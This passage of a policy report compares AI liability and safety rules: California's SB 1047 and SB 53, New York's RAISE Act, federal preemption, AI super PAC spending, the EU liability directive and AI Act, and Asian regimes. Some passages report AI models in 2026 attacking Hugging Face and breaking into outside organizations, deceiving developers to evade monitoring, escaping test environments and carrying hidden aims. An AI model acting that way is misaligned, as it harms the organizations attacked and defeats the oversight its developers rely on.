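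Anthropic's influence is the easiest to trace. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener asking him to drop a planned regulator and to stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm occurred. In August he dropped the regulator but kept a smaller board. He also limited the penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. Wiener said the changes addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

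The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, which could create "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Industry groups had made a similar argument, but that does not prove they persuaded him. He also did not keep to this principle, since the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold.

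### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

That law was SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented it as good for both safety and innovation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

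| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Those that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Same as SB 53 |
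| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under both state laws, a large developer's framework must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. But neither law sets a minimum amount of testing, so a developer with a weak framework complies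 by following it, and may weaken it further if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also states that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so investors' losses can never make an accident a catastrophe under the law. New York requires more disclosure about investors. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a large developer must name certain owners in a statement that it renews every two years, and must help pay for a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can also write further rules, a broad power that California did not give its agency, and these rules could make New York's law stricter without another vote.

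The reporting duty in SB 53 is narrower than the one in SB 1047, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. SB 1047 covered a critical failure of a developer's controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about the attack.

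### Who weakened the bills?

Late amendments weakened SB 53. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the version dated September 5, lists the changes. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

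Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked Wiener for the recent improvements but still opposed the bill. They wanted a 60-day period to correct violations before any penalty, more flexible deadlines and smaller fines, but did not get them. Their letter is decent evidence that industry pressure changed the bill, though it does not link each cut to a particular request. It is much weaker evidence of pressure from investors, because they did not write it.

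The groups also disliked the exemption for companies with lower revenue, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, usually complains that rules burden small companies too much.

Anthropic supported the weaker SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did, and that without such a law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic's support is partly self-interested, because a company gains when the law makes its rivals adopt its practices, but its reasoning fits the race described earlier.

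The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," as eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported, and set penalties of up to $30 million. The final law drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalty to a tenth of that amount. Governor Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she negotiated the changes with lawmakers over the following months. The final law is weaker, as companies and investors wanted, but this does not show who persuaded her.

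### Could a fine change the decision to launch?

In the early-launch example, where a developer skipped six months of tests, a fine it was certain to pay would have to reach about $9 billion before shareholders preferred to wait. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a fine that large would require 9,000 violations. Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace, and its reserves after the share sale could cover the maximum penalty for one violation about 250,000 times.

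SB 53 is even weaker against smaller companies. A developer that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, yet the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

SB 1047's fines would not have been enough either. Even at the 30 percent rate, a fine would have reached $9 billion only for a model trained with $30 billion of compute. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases mattered more. The launch in the example created $20 billion of expected harm for a $10 billion gain, so the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop it, whatever the shareholders preferred. But the state would have needed to learn about the danger in time and convince the judge that the estimate of a 1 percent accident risk was sound.

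SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general ask for an order like that. He could try to use California's general unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices and is one basis of the state's pending suit against OpenAI.

Publicity may influence developers more than the fines do. A developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing, even if it skipped outside testing, and customers, insurers and journalists can compare its report with its rivals' reports. It may redact trade secrets but must keep the full version for five years. The public sees much less of what happens before a release, because the incident reports and quarterly summaries are confidential. California will publish anonymous overall figures on incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028.

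The published documents could also help people who sue later. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend a month testing whether a model can help people make biological weapons, but managers cut the testing to a week to meet a launch date. An attack then causes $5 billion of losses, and the victims sue for negligence. They could use the broken promise to show the jury what the company had considered necessary. If this raised their chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, the developer's expected damages would rise by $1 billion, a thousand times the fine. SB 53 leaves such claims intact. It also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, which makes the evidence more likely to come out.

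### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to pass a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed.

President Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). DWT's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Such an order cannot cancel a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress has to override it. The administration's later policy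 framework asks Congress to override state AI laws, including those on AI development.

Two proposals in 2026 combined an override of state AI laws with federal duties for developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The audit requirement would go further than either state law now does.

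In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft is closer to SB 1047 than any law a state has enacted, so whether an override would weaken safety rules depends on what replaces the state laws. Dozens of AI bills were pending by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and by early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

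Other bills would change who can sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead limit lawsuits against developers. If a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used an AI tool and made a harmful mistake, the client could sue the professional but generally not the developer, as long as the developer had published documents describing the model and how it should behave. A developer that acted recklessly would lose this protection.

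The Illinois bill described earlier offers a similar exchange for catastrophes. A developer gives up very little for the protection if it only has to publish documents. SB 1047 instead treated the quality of a safety protocol as relevant but not conclusive evidence of whether a developer had been careful.

### The investors' case for one national rule

a16z, as Andreessen Horowitz is also known, wants Congress to set the rules for AI development and the states to police harmful uses within their borders. To stop fraud, for example, it would rather prosecute fraudsters than make everyone who builds a general tool assess how a fraudster might use it. That approach is less persuasive for a catastrophe that nobody could pay for.

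The firm's second argument is that differing state rules would help the largest developers compete, because they already have the lawyers and compliance staff. If every state required its own $200,000 audit each year, the fifty audits would cost $10 million a year. That is a tenth of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million a year, but less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

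SB 53 and the RAISE Act are poor examples of this problem because they are nearly identical, place most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and let the state accept equivalent federal incident reports. The argument applies better to state rules that cover every company using AI for tasks such as hiring. Anthropic also preferred a federal law but supported SB 53 because it did not expect Washington to agree on one in time.

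### Political spending and the 2026 elections

Investors have also put money into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the industry (Fortune, 2025). Its network wants light regulation and national rules in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the industry's groups also meant to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules.

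Filings up to March 31, 2026, collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), show who paid:

| Donor to Leading the Future | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $0.1 million |

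These five account for over 99 percent of the $75.5 million the committee had raised. The group claimed $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but NOTUS reported that this figure included affiliated committees and nonprofits. One of those nonprofits, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to the filings tracker Citation Needed. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

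Some AI money supports stronger safeguards through the rival network, Public First, which relies heavily on Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used on elections. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI policy could provoke "political backlash," but it expects to keep backing political groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

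The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. The side that spent less won, so it is hard to attribute the result to money alone. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation in his place.

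In the general election, both networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest spending in a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost.

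A group can raise its overall win rate by supporting candidates who are sure to win, so the rate is a poor measure of its influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, was the model for Leading the Future. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Campaign money can influence lawmakers without deciding an election, if they change their votes for fear of an expensive campaign against them. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Congress passed a major cryptocurrency bill the industry had wanted after Fairshake spent heavily in 2024. That timing fits the explanation, but the new president and many lawmakers also supported the industry for their own reasons. For AI, the timing so far doesn't help show whether spending has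 had this effect. The last cuts to SB 53 came within two weeks of Leading the Future's launch, and New York finished weakening the RAISE Act three months before the primary that Bores lost. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test, because lawmakers who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores will have to vote on whether to override the law he wrote.

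## How do the European Union, Britain and Asia assign responsibility?

A developer that sells its models worldwide must also follow other countries' rules. The European Union has the most complete set. One law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective software, and another requires developers to reduce risks before anyone is hurt. Britain, China, South Korea and Japan mostly leave compensation to older laws and differ widely in what they require before a model is released.

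### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products first marketed after December 8, 2026. It lists software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems therefore count as manufacturers. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) adds that the directive covers software as a service, so it applies to a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody developed or supplied it as part of a business.

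Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

Suppose a chatbot tells a diabetic woman to take the wrong dose of insulin, and she ends up in the hospital. If she can show that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or violated a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries. If the technology is too complex for her to prove the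 defect or its link to her injury, she only has to show that what she can't prove is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In an earlier example, a developer left out a $300 million safeguard because it expected to pay only $200 million in damages. If rules like these raised the victims' chance of winning in court from 40 to 70 percent, the developer would expect to pay $350 million, and the safeguard would cost less than the damages.

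Victims can sue the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component. If the maker is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the maker's authorized representative. Each liable company can owe the full amount. A developer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect, and neither contracts nor national laws can limit its liability to the victim. An EU country therefore could not adopt the cap on damages that Andreessen Horowitz suggested for the United States.

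Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for work. The directive will make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses someone's money through a bad trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

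Models that are still in testing also fall outside the directive, because a company can defend itself by proving that it never marketed the product or put it into use. A claim under the directive over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July would have failed both because the victim was a company and because the models were not yet on sale.

Another defense, which could matter a great deal for frontier models, frees a developer from liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If nobody knows how to detect a hidden aim in a model, the developer might escape liability for the harm the model does. However, this test applies for as long as the developer controls the model, so the defense would fail once researchers found a way to detect the problem. A developer that can still update a model is also liable for failing to provide an update needed to keep it safe.

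Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and whom to hold responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and not all were ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its law on October 27. Austria finished consulting on a draft on November 12, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. If a country is late, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law as consistently with the directive as they can, but that may not be enough for software to count as a product.

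### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which drafts and enforces EU laws, proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims based on carelessness. It would have helped companies as well as individuals claim compensation for any harm that national law recognizes, including discrimination and lost money. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached its duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach affected what the AI did. Kierans and colleagues point out that the draft defined this duty as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law. A developer's breach of some EU safety rules for AI could therefore have helped a victim win.

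The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Technology companies had lobbied against the proposal, but the public record does not show how much this influenced the decision.

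Without the directive, these claims depend on national law. If a rogue model shut down a payments system and a shop in Lyon and a shop in Warsaw each lost €20,000, the Lyon shop would have to prove its case under French law and the Warsaw shop under Polish law, both without the help of the directive's presumptions.

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian lawmaker Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many companies behind an AI product. Stanciuc describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks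 on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a center-right lawmaker, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This is a reasonable answer to a call for more precautions, but the Act does little for people already hurt, because its fines do not go to victims.

### The AI Act's duties for developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must document how they built each model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

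Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons. Kierans and colleagues note that 10,000 registered business users in the EU count as evidence of a large market impact. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. They also have to test the model for dangerous behavior, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

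The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission to release a model, but its duty to reduce risk goes further than the American state laws, which let a developer comply by following its own published plan. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, which narrows the difference in practice. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply, and it lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable as long as they justify the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act.

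One part of the code deals with internal pressures that investors and competition can create. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing independent assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to explain to a regulator why its safety team received much less computing power than the company had promised.

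### Fines and enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

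If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. That is still well short of the roughly $9 billion needed to make shareholders prefer waiting in the early-launch example. They would prefer to wait, however, if they expected the Commission to discover the problem and permanently shut the company out of the European market, and if that market provided more than about 8 percent of the company's value.

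Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, but may have had no duty to tell California.

The attack is now a test of how far the Act reaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents about their summer incidents, in which Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organizations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, asking among other things whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

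Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act applies. The Commission might respond that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

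If the exemption covers internal testing, some of the most serious dangers of frontier development will fall outside the Act. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months before European rules applied to it, though the Commission could still ask about the developer's other models already on sale.

The Commission may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

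In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed some of its other parts. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and higher costs than expected. The delay does not affect general-purpose models (Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*), though developers have until August 2027 to bring those released before August 2025 into line. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

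### Britain

Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced a bill by early 2026. British law does not specifically require developers to test these models before release. Many developers voluntarily let the government's AI Security Institute test their models. The institute has considerable technical expertise but cannot block a release.

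In Britain, people injured by a model can sue for negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods, but it is unclear whether software counts as goods unless it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing the act in 2025. Britain already has a simpler system for self-driving cars, in which the car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

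Britain has no penalty specifically for unsafe frontier models. Existing regulators enforce their own laws, some with large fines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking online safety rules, but those rules cover only some chatbots.

### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register with the government. Under a technical standard, companies are to check answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and political content, such as threats to the socialist system. A model could pass them and still pose the dangers that most concern safety researchers.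 The rules exempt research that is not offered to the public.

Under Chinese law, developers are liable for carelessness, and manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that a chatbot was a service, not a product, so the man suing the company had to prove carelessness. The chatbot had given him false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company and that he had not proved carelessness.

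The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main enforcer, can order a company to suspend its service. Serious violations of the privacy law can cost up to 5 percent of annual revenue.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations to train have to assess and reduce risks, monitor for accidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the law. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

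Victims in South Korea can sue for negligence. The country's strict product liability law covers physical goods, so it may not apply to a chatbot. Where it does apply, a manufacturer that knew about a defect and failed to act can owe up to three times the victim's loss if the defect killed or seriously hurt someone.

Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. A headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates the policy. The law has no fines and no binding duty to test a model before release. Japanese product liability law covers only physical objects, including the software inside them, so someone harmed by a chatbot on a website would normally have to prove carelessness.

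| | Before release | Who pays for injuries | Maximum penalty | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks; notify the Commission | Manufacturer, even if careful | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; loss of market access | European Commission |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | Careless developer; strict liability for software uncertain | None specific to frontier models | Existing regulators |
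| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Careless developer, according to one court | Suspension; up to 5% of revenue under privacy law | Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks above 10²⁶ operations | Careless developer; strict liability for software uncertain | About $20,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | No binding duty | Careless developer | None | Prime minister's AI headquarters, by advice only |
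| United States | No general federal duty; California requires a safety framework and report, as New York will from January 2027 | Careless developer; strict product liability in some cases | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York | State attorneys general |

### Does state funding reduce the pressure for speed?

Chinese developers raise much less money than American ones, and a larger share of it comes from the state. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, raised about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in March 2025 from investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, raising about $560 million. MiniMax, whose earlier backers included Alibaba and Tencent, listed the next day and raised about $620 million. Together, the two listings raised about 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in November.

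State investors can be more patient than venture funds. China's national venture capital fund, which began operating in December 2025, is meant to last 20 years, about twice as long as an ordinary fund. Unlike private investors, a government also has a reason to care about harm to outsiders, since some of them are its citizens. Suppose a state owned 5 percent of the developer in the early-launch example, and its citizens would bear a quarter of the $2 trillion in accident damage. The state's share of the gain from launching early would be $445 million, but its citizens would lose $5 billion on average. A government that counted those losses would want to wait unless its citizens bore less than about 2 percent of the damage.

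But governments also make demands that rush developers. City funds in China usually expect the companies they back to bring jobs and tax revenue. Officials who manage state money can get into trouble for losing it, so they often ask for the right to sell their shares back if a company misses a deadline for going public. One law firm estimated that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals included a right of this kind, the Financial Times reported in 2024. Such a deadline can push a company to grow quickly even if its investors are willing to hold their shares for decades.

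Zhipu also needed money from the stock market. In 2024 it spent about seven times its revenue on research and development, so state money alone was unlikely to support it for long. As a listed company, it must now publish results regularly, which exposes it to the short-term pressures that Caskey and Ozel found in American companies.

South Korea's government deliberately created a race in August 2025, when it chose five teams to build national AI models and gave them access to chips and data. It planned to judge them about every six months and drop the weakest, and it eliminated two in January 2026. This is staged financing with shorter deadlines than most venture funds set. The government could have made safety a larger part of the contest, and other governments that pay for AI could give safety more weight when they decide which teams to fund.

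State funding therefore seems to redirect the pressure for speed more than reduce it. There is little evidence on how state funding affects safety. Z.ai received a D in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, but so did the privately funded DeepSeek and Meta. A state that owns part of a developer may also be reluctant to punish it, because a fine would reduce the value of the state's shares.

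### An injury across borders

Suppose the woman with diabetes lives in Munich, and an American company developed the chatbot. The wrong dose cost her €40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. She also lost €15,000 by following the chatbot's investment advice.

Consumers in the EU can usually sue a foreign company in their own country's courts if it markets its services there, and a German court would normally apply German law. If the company released the chatbot after December 8, 2026, she could use the new product liability rules to claim the €40,000 without proving carelessness. For the €15,000, she would need another legal basis, such as a breach of contract. The AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and a court might have to decide whether she could also sue that representative.

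If she lived in Manchester, an English court could probably hear the case because she was hurt in England, but she would have to show that the chatbot counted as goods or that the company had been careless. In Seoul or Osaka, she would probably have to prove carelessness. The company's Korean representative would answer to the ministry but would not have to pay her compensation.

She would then have to collect the money. Large American developers have European subsidiaries and customers, so a German court could order payment from the company's money in Europe. She could also ask an American court to enforce the judgment, which most states will do if the foreign trial was fair. A victim in Florida with a judgment against a Chinese developer could have much more trouble collecting if the company had no assets in the United States, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments.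 A state fund with a minority stake in the developer would have the same limited liability as any other shareholder.

Open-weight models can shift the cost to a smaller company. If a startup in Berlin had downloaded a Chinese developer's model and sold the chatbot under its own name, the startup would count as the manufacturer. The woman could sue it easily, but it might have only €10,000. She could also sue the Chinese developer as the maker of a defective component if it had supplied the model as part of a business and the model itself was defective. EU countries may set up funds to compensate victims when a liable company is insolvent, but they are not required to.

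### Do strict rules drive investment elsewhere?

Investors often warn that strict rules will send AI money to other countries, and investment totals seem to support them. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, compared with $2.6 billion in France and $2.0 billion in Germany.

The claim doesn't fit other countries well. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but attracted only $4.5 billion in investment, about as much as France and Germany together. Japan has some of the lightest rules of any large economy and attracted about $1 billion. China requires many companies to pass an assessment before release and attracted $9.3 billion, the second most in the world. The United States was also far ahead before the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021.

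Europe lacks capital for reasons that have little to do with AI rules. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi found that the EU raises only 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States. He also blamed differences between national markets, which make it harder for startups to expand. France's leading developer, Mistral, still raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, after the AI Act's duties for its models took effect. Most of the money came from a strategic investor, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

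The better evidence for the investors' claim comes from the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones, and the drop was larger for young companies and those that relied on data. This comparison over time is more convincing than a ranking of countries, but it covers only the short term. The GDPR also applies to almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strictest model duties fall on a few large developers. Those duties probably have a smaller effect on investment, though enforcement is too recent for anyone to have measured it.

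### How market access carries rules abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that moved its headquarters from Paris to Texas would have the same duties as long as it sold its model in the EU. To end those duties, it would have to leave the EU market and give up hundreds of millions of potential customers.

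European rules can also protect people outside Europe. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on tests and safeguards so that it can sell a model in the EU. Since training a separate model for each region would cost far more, customers in Brazil and India will probably get the model that passed the tests. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect." It works best for precautions built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. It is weaker for safeguards that a developer can switch off by country, and absent if the developer withholds the product from Europe. In 2024, for example, Meta's license barred people and companies based in the EU from using some new models that could process images.

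Access to the EU market gives the Commission some leverage even before it imposes a fine. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. But the United States can also use access to its own market as leverage. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate competition law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The Commission may therefore have to consider the cost to European carmakers and other exporters when it decides whether to fine an American AI developer.
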